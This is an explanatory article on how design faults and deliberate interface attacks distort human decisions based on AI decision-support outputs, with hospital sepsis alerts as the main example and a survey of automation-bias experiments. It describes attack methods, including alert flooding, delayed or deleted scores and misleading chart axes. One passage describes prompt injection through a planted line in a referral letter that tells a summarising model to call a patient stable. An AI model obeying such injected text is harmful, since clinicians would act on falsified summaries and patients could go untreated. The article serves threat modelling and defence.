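# Security threats through the interface between people and AI decision-support outputs

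## What decision-support interfaces show, and how a decision can go wrong there

A *decision-support system* produces output, such as a score, alert, recommendation, chart or block of text, that informs a decision a person still makes. The *decision-maker* is the person who reads the output and decides, such as a clinician, plant operator, analyst or caseworker. In medicine, the term "decision support" covers many kinds of tool. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains which of these tools the US Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices, cites a list that includes computerised alerts, reminders, order sets for particular conditions, patient summaries and diagnostic support.

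Hospital software that estimates the risk of sepsis is a convenient running example. Sepsis is the body's dysregulated response to infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that it affects 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million of them. Sepsis is hard to spot early, but treatment does more good the earlier it starts, so many hospitals run software that recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay.

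### From the patient record to the order

Boussina and colleagues studied a tool called COMPOSER, which two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using in December 2022. Once an hour, a cloud platform pulls each patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current medication from the electronic record. A neural network uses these to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the data differ too much from the training cases, perhaps because somebody mistyped a value, the model flags the case as "indeterminate".

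The platform then writes the score and the measurements that contributed most to it into a flowsheet in the patient's record. A score above a fixed threshold triggers an alert, which appears when a nurse opens the chart. It warns that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis and lists the main factors behind the score. The nurse can choose one of three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately. The last reply opens a secure chat with the physician, who decides whether to order antibiotics, fluids or more tests.

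The score passes through a threshold, an alert, a nurse's judgement and perhaps a chat message before anyone orders anything. The physician may know of the score only from what the nurse writes. The reply button "No infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours and either of the other replies silences it for twelve, so a mistaken click can keep a patient off the screen for most of a shift.

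The *interface* here means everything between the model's raw output and the decision-maker's understanding of it, including wording, scores, charts, explanations, citations, alerts, default options and the order of steps. It extends beyond the screen to the threshold and the rule that a chart must be open before the alert can appear.

An *explanation* is text, highlighting or feature weights that the system shows beside an output to give the reason for it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the explanation page in TREWS, another sepsis tool, which lists the measurements that went into the model and stars the most important ones. The developers chose these by replacing each value with the population average and ranking the values by how far the predicted risk moved. Clinicians see the stars but not the ranking, so they cannot tell whether one starred value accounts for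 nearly the whole score or only slightly outweighs a value with no star. A star marks a value's effect on the model's prediction, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mark the cause of the illness. The same page asks the clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it, and has a section for placing orders, so a clinician can read the explanation, make a judgement and order treatment within a few clicks.

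Tools like these can help patients. After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model of the earlier period. Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients, and they say their design cannot establish cause and effect. Still, the result is a reason to count it as a loss when a nurse ignores a correct alert.

### One score, four displays

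The 2026 review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* concludes that a sepsis model's practical value depends partly on how hospitals deliver its alerts and how staff interpret and act on them. For example, if a patient's sepsis score is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, a hospital could show that score in at least four ways.

The plainest is the number itself, such as a sepsis score of 30. Many readers will take it for a 30% chance of sepsis, and nothing on the screen confirms or corrects that reading. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product of the records company Epic Systems, on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To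 compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 30 would be above the threshold at two of the four sites and below it at the others. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, which is one reason the same score may not mean the same thing everywhere. Of the patients who crossed the threshold, between 13% and 26% had sepsis, depending on the site.

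A display can add some of the missing context. The cardiac arrest monitor in *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* shows the two alarm limits, 40 and 70, and how many minutes ago the software computed the score. A nurse can see that a score is 22 minutes old, but she can't learn from either addition how often patients who score above a limit go on to arrest.

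The hospital could instead turn the score into a red alert, which is faster to read but hides how far the score is from the threshold. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* describes a planned tool that shows a child's probability of needing oxygen as green below 20%, yellow from 20% to 40% and red above 40%. Children at 21% and 39% both show yellow, while a child at 41% shows red and gets a respiratory consultation within two hours. A coloured alert also doesn't show how often such alerts are false. COMPOSER's designers set its threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and earlier work had found that only 20.1% of alerts at that setting were correct, but correct and false alerts look the same on screen.

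The absence of an alert is also ambiguous. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner health system sorted patients into four risk categories and interrupted staff only for the top two, to avoid alert fatigue. A nurse who gets no alert therefore cannot infer that the model found nothing concerning. The delirium tool in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* shows no symbol for low-risk patients, so an empty cell could mean a low score or, if the software had failed, no score. The patient deterioration warning system described in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* avoids this ambiguity by showing a grey icon when there is no score.

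That deterioration system puts its icons in a column of the ward's patient list, and a hospital could also sort the list by risk. Our patient might then appear third of twenty. A rank shows whom to visit first, but not how much the patients' risks differ or whether any of them is in danger. On a quiet night the top patient may be fairly well, while on a bad night even the tenth may need antibiotics. A colour can also represent a rank. The delirium tool's red icon marks the 95th percentile and above, which compares a patient with other patients but doesn't give a probability.

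Finally, a language model could write the result up as a paragraph. In an invented example, it writes, "Rising lactate and falling blood pressure point to early sepsis. Start broad-spectrum antibiotics." This reads like a colleague's note, but it omits the score of 30, the threshold, the false alarm rate and any other diagnosis that would fit. The reader cannot see which words came from the record and which the model supplied. The closest case in the FDA guidance is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalise the summary, but the review is useful only if the professional goes back to the findings.

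### Design faults and interface attacks

An *interface threat* is a way the interface can cause a wrong decision. It can come from a *design fault*, which is an unintentionally misleading feature, such as the ambiguous empty cell. It can also come from an *interface attack*, in which someone changes what the decision-maker sees, how much they see, or when they see it, in order to alter the decision. Someone with access to the sepsis tool might replace the listed reasons with more convincing ones, delay an alert by three hours, or lower the threshold until staff on the ward get so many alerts that they stop reading them.

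A design fault and an attack can look exactly alike on the screen. An alert may be late because of a slow server or because an intruder delayed it. Intent matters because it affects whether testing will reveal the problem. A design fault stays in place, so a hospital that tests the display on ordinary cases has a fair chance of finding it. An attacker can choose the patient and the moment, and leave every test case unaffected. Attackers can also exploit faults they did not create. Where staff already read an empty cell as "low risk", an attacker can mislead them just by deleting a score.

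The paragraph display is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. In the sepsis example, the attacker could add a line to a referral letter instructing the model to describe the patient as stable. The clinician would then read the attacker's wording in the hospital's own format, even though the attacker never tampered with the display.

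Security engineers keep track of such routes with a *threat model*, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, where they can reach it and what would stop them. Engineers have formal methods for building one, and much of the work is finding each *trust boundary*, a point where data passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees. COMPOSER has a fairly clear trust boundary where the cloud platform writes its score into the hospital's record. The referral letter crosses another trust boundary when it enters the record from outside. The step from screen to clinician is easier to overlook because no data format changes there.

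An interface threat can lead a decision-maker into *overreliance*, which is accepting a wrong output, or *underreliance*, which is rejecting a correct one. Both terms describe only the result, so a nurse who checks thoroughly and still follows a false alert has over-relied. One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. FDA divides the resulting errors into commission, where the professional follows incorrect advice, and omission, where the professional fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The agency adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider other information. FDA regulates sepsis alerts as devices partly because they support time-critical decisions.

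### How often the decision is wrong

For a yes/no decision, such as whether to treat for sepsis, simple arithmetic connects these terms. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the decision-maker accepts, and *r* the share of right outputs that the decision-maker rejects. Then:

P(wrong decision) = e·a + (1 − e)·r

The left-hand term is overreliance and the right-hand term is underreliance. With only two options, rejecting a wrong output always gives the correct answer, so there is no further term. An attack on the model raises *e*, while an attack on the interface raises *a* or *r* and can leave the model's measured accuracy unchanged.

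All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | e | a | r | Wrong output accepted | Right output rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 40% | 5% | 2.00% | 4.75% | 6.75% |
| Interface attack that raises trust | 5% | 90% | 5% | 4.50% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| Interface attack that destroys trust | 5% | 40% | 30% | 2.00% | 28.50% | 30.50% |
| Attack on the model | 20% | 40% | 5% | 8.00% | 4.00% | 12.00% |

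When the model is accurate, general distrust causes more wrong decisions than general overtrust. The formula multiplies *a* by 0.05 and *r* by 0.95, so a one-point rise in *r* adds 19 times as many wrong decisions as a one-point rise in *a*. A clinician who accepted every output would be wrong 5% of the time, less than the 6.75% in the table's first row, because she would never reject a right one. An attacker who wants to destroy the tool's usefulness across a whole ward would do better to make staff distrust it than to make them overtrust it.

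This depends heavily on which outputs one counts. At MetroHealth, 1.8% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues analysed involved sepsis, and at the 60% threshold the model correctly gave no alert for 96% of the others. By simple arithmetic, about 5% of its yes/no outputs were wrong, close to the invented figure in the table. But nearly all of those outputs were cases where the model gave no alert. Among the patients it did flag, 80% did not have sepsis. For a nurse who sees only the alerts, *e* is therefore 0.80, and the conclusion reverses. With the invented values of *a* and *r*, 33% of her decisions are wrong. Raising *a* to 0.90 increases that to 73%, while raising *r* to 0.30 increases it only to 38%. An equal change in *a* has more effect than one in *r* only when more than half the outputs are wrong.

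The formula also gives an unnecessary course of antibiotics the same weight as a missed case of sepsis, though few clinicians would consider them equally serious. The values *a* and *r* are averages, so they are irrelevant to an attacker who targets one particular patient.

If that attacker has already made the output wrong for his chosen patient, *e* is 1, the underreliance term disappears, and the chance of a wrong decision is *a*. At the invented starting value of 0.40, the clinician rejects the false output three times in five and the attack fails. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, make the same point in general terms: fooling the model is not enough, because the wrong output must still carry through to the final decision. Their analysis assumes that the attack cannot deceive the person's own judgement, but an interface attack can. If the attacker can also put a persuasive list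 of reasons beside the false score, and this raises *a* from 0.40 to 0.90, his chance of success on that patient more than doubles.

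## Theories of attack through what the decision-maker sees

The theory began in network security, where analysts watch charts of traffic that strangers send. *Countering Security Information Overload through Alert and Packet Visualization* (Conti, Abdullah and colleagues, 2006) describes the Georgia Tech campus network, where a handful of analysts looked after more than 4 terabytes of data a day. Nobody can read that much, so analysts depend on charts and alerts. Anyone who can send traffic to the network can alter those charts a little without breaking into the analysts' computers. Similarly, anyone who can add to a patient's record can partly influence what a sepsis tool displays.

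### Overloading and deceiving the analyst

Conti, Ahamad and Stasko (2005) turned this observation into a general framework in *Attacking information visualization system usability overloading and deceiving the human*. They hold that an attacker can target the visualisation system as well as its user's perceptual, cognitive and motor capabilities. Their examples come from network security, but they consider the framework applicable to almost any system that turns data into pictures. Conti (2006) named several specific attacks in a talk, *Malware Cinema*, that help show what each target involves.

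The most familiar kind of attack targets the system. For example, an attacker can send so much data that the software falls behind and the analyst sees information that is minutes old.

Attacks on perception exploit what the eye cannot pick out. In what Conti calls an occlusion attack, an intruder could send decoy traffic whose marks on the chart cover those of the traffic he wants to conceal. A precision attack exploits the screen's limited resolution. Network ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate, run from 0 to 65,535. On an axis 1,000 pixels tall, about 66 ports share each row of pixels, so a connection to a suspicious port can light up the same dot as an ordinary one. This is deceiving, because the analyst sees a normal picture and has no reason to look further.

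Attacks on cognition give the analyst more information than she can process. The clearest example is jamming, which fills the display with noise. Conti's slides give figures for the "tipping point" at which a tool's output overwhelms its user. For Snort, a program that raises alerts about possible intrusions, it was 30 alerts for students and 1,183 for professionals. The slides give no method, so these figures are rough at best. Still, they suggest that an attacker needs to know who is on duty, since 100 false alerts would overwhelm a student but might barely affect a professional.

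Motor attacks make the analyst spend time on manual work. One example is what Conti calls an autoscale attack, which exploits the way many displays automatically rescale their axes to fit the data. If ordinary values run from 0 to 100 and an attacker inserts a single value of 10,000, the ordinary values shrink into the bottom 1% of the chart. The analyst then has to zoom in by hand, and must do so again whenever the attacker sends another extreme value.

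These theories commonly predict that an attacker can stop people from finding and acting on information even while the computers keep running. *Countering Denial of Information Attacks* (2005), the abstract of a talk Conti gave at the hacker convention DEF CON, calls these "denial of information" attacks. The name adapts "denial of service", in which an attacker floods a machine until it stops responding. The abstract distinguishes them from everyday overload, such as irrelevant search results, which is usually not malicious.

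### Charts that mislead without a false number

In *Black Hat Visualization* (2017), Correll and Heer considered a different attacker, the person who designs the chart. In their example, a data scientist called Alex wants to inform a stakeholder called Brook, but the data must pass through Erin, a malicious designer. Erin is a "man in the middle", the security term for someone who secretly controls a channel between two others. She can choose from many possible charts and picks one likely to mislead Brook.

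Erin can mislead people without changing any data. People read charts using learned conventions, such as the expectation that a bar's height is proportional to its value. A chart that breaks a convention can mislead even if it maps every value correctly.

Suppose a bar chart shows a patient's blood oxygen saturation as 98% yesterday and 96% today. On an axis that starts at zero, the two bars are almost the same height. If the axis starts at 95, today's bar is one unit tall and yesterday's is three, so the patient appears to have lost two-thirds of something. In general, for values *x* and *y* on an axis that starts at *b*:

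apparent ratio = (y − b) / (x − b)

For values of 96 and 98, the ratio of their plotted heights is 1.33 if the axis starts at 90, 3 if it starts at 95, and 21 if it starts at 95.9. The designer can therefore get almost any ratio while keeping every label on the chart accurate.

Requiring all axes to start at zero would not solve the problem. A fall in oxygen saturation from 98% to 88% would worry most clinicians, yet on a zero-based axis the bar gets only about a tenth shorter. Someone who wanted ward staff to miss the change could do so while following the rule. Whether an axis misleads depends on which differences matter for the decision, and that can't be determined by testing the chart alone.

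Correll and Heer describe three other kinds of attack. One is data manipulation, which includes choosing how to group true values. Their example is university admissions, illustrated here with invented numbers. Department X admits 80 of 100 men and 18 of 20 women, while Department Y admits 4 of 20 men and 30 of 100 women. Each department admits women at a higher rate, but the university as a whole admits 70% of men and 40% of women, because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants. Erin can truthfully chart either the departmental rates or the combined rates, and the two charts would lead Brook to opposite conclusions.

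Another form of attack is obfuscation, which makes information hard to extract. Republicans in the US House of Representatives drew a flowchart of the health plan that became the Affordable Care Act, with clashing colours and crossing lines that made the plan look incomprehensible. The designer Robert Palmer redrew the same connections as a much cleaner chart. An attacker could get a similar effect on a dashboard by placing the chart that undermines their case where the reader has to scroll to find it, or by surrounding it with a dozen charts that weakly support the opposite conclusion.

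The last is the nudge, a small design choice that favours one reading. In an earlier experiment that Correll and Heer cite, viewers of polling data were more confident that a candidate would underperform when they saw a bar chart than a violin plot, which draws the spread of likely values as a symmetrical shape. People tend to judge outcomes inside the bar as more likely than those above it. Correll and Heer say that nudges are hard to spot and in some cases unavoidable. This complicates their theory, because if every display favours some reading, there may be no neutral version to compare an attack with.

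*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations* (Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues, 2024) examines software that takes on the designer's role by using machine learning to generate charts, and works through five example attacks that trick analysts. The attacker manipulates the machine learning so that the software produces a misleading chart, even if everyone who built the display is honest.

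### Exhausting the computer and the person

*DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) also concerns overload, but in teams where a person works with an AI system. It builds on the sponge attack, in which someone feeds a model inputs that take unusually large amounts of computation. In one demonstration it cites, such inputs raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Tag and colleagues propose that an attacker could drain human effort in a similar way, and they call the combined attack "dual denial of decision".

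Most attacks on a classifier push a case across the decision boundary so that the model gives the wrong answer. A dual denial of decision attack instead moves the case to a region where the model still classifies it correctly but with little confidence. The system then refers the case to a person, as the attacker intended.

In a hypothetical example, a system handles 200 cases in a shift and refers 5% of them to a clinician, who spends four minutes on each. The clinician therefore reviews 10 cases in 40 minutes. If an attacker makes another 40 cases look uncertain, the clinician has to review 50 cases, which takes 200 minutes, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged.

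Tag and colleagues predict slower decisions, more mistakes and less trust. They cite research in which people's performance declined significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, so the extra cases created by an attack would also make people less attentive to the genuine ones. In their medical scenario, an attacker makes an imaging system less certain of its diagnosis and makes it highlight the wrong parts of the scan. The clinician examines irrelevant areas, orders unnecessary tests and perhaps calls in a colleague whom other patients need. In their airport scenario, the attacker buys advertising screens behind the automated passport gates. The images on them disrupt the face recognition software, and travellers queue for the human officers.

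These are scenarios, and the paper contains no experiment. The evidence doesn't yet support the word "dual" either. In nearly all the examples, the attack exhausts only the person, and Tag and colleagues say that it remains to be verified whether an attacker could craft inputs that affect the machine and the person at the same time. Exhausting the person is probably the more serious threat because, as they point out, an organisation can easily add computers but can't add clinicians in the middle of a shift.

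### The attack literature and its missing person

Fan and colleagues argue that research on attacks against AI mostly assumes that a system acts on its outputs without human involvement. To check, they reviewed papers from 2021 to 2025, starting from a public list of 9,275 preprints about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Searching titles and abstracts for words such as "human", "trust" and "usability" left 5,719 papers. They then used software to compare each abstract with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the closest matches by hand.

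Nine papers remained, or about 0.1% of the list. Four were about trust in AI, three about ethical and social implications, and two about human perception. None fell under the heading of effects on decision-making.

The true share is probably higher. The search list also includes words like "confidence" and "behavior", which often describe models, so the first filter let through many papers. The comparison of abstracts may then have removed relevant papers that used unexpected vocabulary. The review found nothing for 2021, yet it cites a study from that year in which human readers examined manipulated medical images. Also, because the starting list covers attacks on models, it would miss most work on charts and alerts. Still, the share would reach 10% only if the review had missed more than 900 papers, so the general conclusion looks safe.

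Fan and colleagues also offer a model of what happens when the person is there. They treat reliance on the system as a running score:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × apparent quality of the last output

The weight α sets how much past experience counts. The person follows the system while reliance is at or above a threshold, and decides alone once it falls below. Obvious errors lower reliance, so a person who is shown obviously false outputs by an attacker soon stops following the system.

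The model predicts that an attacker can do more damage by waiting. Suppose an attacker can corrupt one output in a run of ten, and a corrupted output always causes a wrong decision while the person trusts the system. Suppose too that an attack at the start makes the person ignore the system for the rest of the run. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the person alone errs 10% of the time and the system errs 20%. With these rates, an attack on the first case leads to 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 wrong decisions on average, while an attack on the last leads to 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8.

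If the system is more accurate than the person, the figures swap and the early attack does more damage. Destroying trust harms decisions only when people do worse without the tool. In the simulated case they do better without it, so losing trust early protects them.

In the simulation, the best plan with two attacks was to strike at the beginning and the end, letting trust recover in between, and further attacks added little or nothing. This result depends on the exact parameter values. In the two-attack comparison, α is 0.8, the starting reliance is 0.80, and an attacked output gets a quality score of 0.3. If only performance affects reliance, the first attack lowers it to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which is exactly the threshold. Normal outputs score 0.7, so if reliance fell any lower, it would rise towards 0.70 but never reach it. Real people may well forgive an early error, but these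 equations don't show that. The simulation involved no human participants, although Fan, Zhang and Yuan later ran an experiment.

### Five effects on the decision-maker

The theories classify attacks by target, technique or timing. A hospital protecting a ward also needs to know how an attack affects the clinician, since very different techniques can have the same effect. Five effects cover the attacks above.

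| Effect | What happens to the decision-maker | Where the idea appears | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | She sees something untrue | Correll and Heer, on altered data | A score of 30 appears as 8 |
| Misleading form | She sees true information in a form that suggests the wrong conclusion | Correll and Heer; Conti and colleagues | A trend chart flattens a dangerous rise |
| Overload | She gets more than she can examine | Conti and colleagues; Tag and colleagues | A lowered threshold triggers dozens of extra alerts |
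| Loss of the display | She gets the output late or never | Conti and colleagues, on attacks against the system | An alert arrives after three hours |
| Induced distrust | She stops believing correct outputs | Fan and colleagues; Tag and colleagues | A week of absurd alerts discredits the next real one |

An attacker who wants staff to miss sepsis in one patient could change her sepsis score from 30 to 8 as it enters the hospital's record. A nurse might catch this false content, because a score of 8 doesn't fit a patient who looks very ill.

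The attacker could instead leave the score alone and add one bogus lactate result to the record. Blood lactate often rises in sepsis, and an increase from 2 to 4 units would be a warning sign. If he inserts a value of 400 and the chart rescales to fit it, the real increase takes up 0.5% of the axis. The bogus value is false content, but most of the damage comes from misleading form, because a nurse who recognises 400 as a typing error and ignores it still can't see the rise.

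An attacker could easily overload staff with alerts because about four in five COMPOSER alerts are already false. If the attacker doubled the number of alerts by adding false ones, only about one in ten would be correct. Staff who started dismissing alerts by habit would then miss the patient's diagnosis, as the attacker intended.

One of these effects can also lead to another, as when false content causes loss of the display. An attacker could trigger a false COMPOSER alert at noon, while the patient is well. The nurse would examine her, correctly conclude that there was no infection and click the reply that silences the alert for eight hours. If sepsis developed at two o'clock, the screen would show no alert until eight, even though the nurse had done nothing wrong.

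Deleting a score counts as a loss of the display, but on a ward where staff read an empty cell as "low risk", it has the same effect as false content. The same attack could therefore belong in different rows at two hospitals, because the classification depends partly on how local staff read the display.

Induced distrust fits least well with the other effects because it describes a state of mind, while they describe what reaches the person. It also overlaps with overload, since too many false alerts can cause both. It is still worth listing separately because it can last after the attack stops. If an attacker sent alerts about plainly healthy patients for a week and then stopped, the nurses would still ignore the system the following Monday. Every output that day might be correct, on time and clearly presented, and an engineer who inspected the system would find nothing wrong.

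### Social engineering and bad design under new names

A sceptic could say that all of this gives new names to social engineering and bad design.

Social engineering means manipulating people into revealing information or acting on an attacker's behalf, for example by sending a fraudulent email to obtain a password. Tag and colleagues distinguish their threat from this because their attacker wants to wear down the team's ability to decide, and can do so by feeding inputs to the AI system without contacting the person. The separation is only partial, since they also allow for attacks that mislead the person directly and draw their account of attention and stress from research on social engineering.

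The sceptic has a point about the psychology, but the route still makes a practical difference. Training against fraudulent emails teaches staff to distrust unexpected senders, but here the message comes from the hospital's own tool. Staff who learned to distrust that tool would start rejecting correct alerts, which might suit the attacker.

A stronger objection is that talk of attackers adds little to what is already known about bad design. In *Misinformed by Visualization*, Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,000 misleading charts and sorted their problems into 74 types that cover both careless and malicious work. Correll and Heer accept that chance or inexperience can produce many of the same charts as malice, but they argue that a designer who prepares for malice will also be protected against incompetence. Preparing only for incompetence is not enough, because an attacker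 can pick cases that ordinary testing missed.

In *Malicious Interface Design*, Conti and Sobiesk define malicious interfaces as ones that somebody deliberately builds to serve goals contrary to the user's, in violation of good design practice. This definition covers a website that tricks visitors into a purchase, but not an intruder who floods a well-designed alert screen, because the people who built the screen meant it to help the user.

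The sceptic can reasonably answer that a screen anyone can flood was never well designed, but this makes planning for an attacker part of good design, which is what the theorists wanted designers to accept. The remaining disagreement is about how large the effects are, which cannot be settled by argument. Correll and Heer called for experiments to measure whether these attacks work and how reliably, and Tag and colleagues listed the vulnerability of human–AI teams as a question for future research.

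## Experiments on misleading design without an attacker

Researchers have often measured how people use AI advice when nobody is trying to deceive them. Some plant errors in the advice, but only to stand in for the mistakes that models make anyway. These experiments estimate two values in the earlier formula, the share of wrong outputs that people accept (*a*) and the share of right outputs that they reject (*r*). Their results can replace some of the invented values in that formula.

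Many of these experiments also mix the effect of wrong advice with the effect of how it is presented. A wrong diagnosis can do harm however it is displayed, and the display can change how readily people accept any diagnosis. Researchers can measure the harm of wrong advice by comparing it with correct advice or no advice. To measure the effect of presentation, they have to keep the advice the same and change only what surrounds it, which few studies do cleanly.

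### Wrong advice from a capable model

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half.

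Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had seen, marked the answers. They gave credit for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

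These averages probably understate the damage in the cases with errors, because only three of the six cases contained one. If the flawed group did as well as the control group on the other three, the 14-point gap in leading diagnoses came entirely from the cases with errors, where it was about 29 points. But the control group was getting good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the flawed group missed. The trial had no group working without AI, which would have separated the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. The trial was also small, with 22 physicians in each group, so a few people could move an average. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover only 44.

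*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and much larger study, did include unaided cases. The 457 participants, hospital clinicians in 13 US states, read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3.

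The harm from biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from ordinary ones. By simple arithmetic, a tool that gave these clinicians both kinds would do more harm than good once more than about one in five predictions were biased. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar pattern, in which correct advice helped a great deal and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

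### How far experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experienced staff catch errors that a trainee would miss. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The system was right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It was wrong on 12 of the next 40.

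When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. They still did more than twice as well as the least experienced, who got about one in five right.

Correct suggestions may have raised some ratings, so the gap between right and wrong suggestions does not measure harm alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the study measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they use a product in practice.

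Two years later, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They used commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans contained at least one false mark that the software had produced on its own.

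This design shows how a reader would have judged the same spot unaided. The table shows both studies, but they measure different things. The mammogram study measures correct ratings, while the brain scan study measures how often a reader was certain there was no aneurysm at a spot the software had falsely marked.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms: correct with right suggestion | Mammograms: correct with wrong suggestion | Brain scans: certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Brain scans: certain there was no aneurysm, with false mark |
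|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

False marks changed the inexperienced readers' recommendations as well as their ratings. They recommended follow-up MRI scans for 9 of 30 false findings without AI and for 21 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers hardly changed, but three readers giving 30 ratings in total are too few to conclude that experts are unaffected, especially as the mammography study found a large gap among very experienced readers.

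The unaided readings also show a problem in how some studies count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, classifies an answer as biased if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But people can make the same mistake without the AI. Kim's inexperienced readers were already less than certain about 11 of the 30 spots before they saw any mark, so counting by agreement alone would attribute doubts to the software that it did not cause.

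The same readiness to believe the software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found every true aneurysm with AI and 69% without it. With AI, they also wrongly flagged more healthy patients, but the increase was not statistically significant.

All the errors in the study were false marks, so the study could not measure what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. In their comments, many readers assumed that the company had tuned its software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about missed aneurysms. An attacker who deleted a true mark might therefore raise less suspicion than one who added a false mark.

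### Whether explanations expose a wrong output

An explanation might alert readers to a model's wrong answer by showing the bad reason behind it. Jabbour's team tested this by giving about half the clinicians image-based explanations alongside the predictions. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw explanations and by 11.3 among those who did not.

That difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from explanations making results 2.7 points worse to making them 7.2 points better. The study therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protect against the loss, but it does not prove them useless, because a 7.2-point improvement would recover more than half of it.

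The null result is more worrying because some of the explanations should have made the models' bias easy to spot. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed the biased models attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the feature, recognise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis and then discount the prediction, and a busy clinician may not get past the first step.

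Other studies of explanations in medical imaging have also found only modest benefits. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate unaided and 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image areas that influenced the model raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

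*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped clinicians judge possible throat infections, but the researchers tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often improves accuracy, so a persuasive explanation with no useful content could also have improved accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects and recommend testing it.

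Explanations seem to have helped in a more demanding test. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases with images. A control group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

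Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the ranked list. Length alone is unlikely to explain this, because the reasoning averaged 189 words and the list 209.

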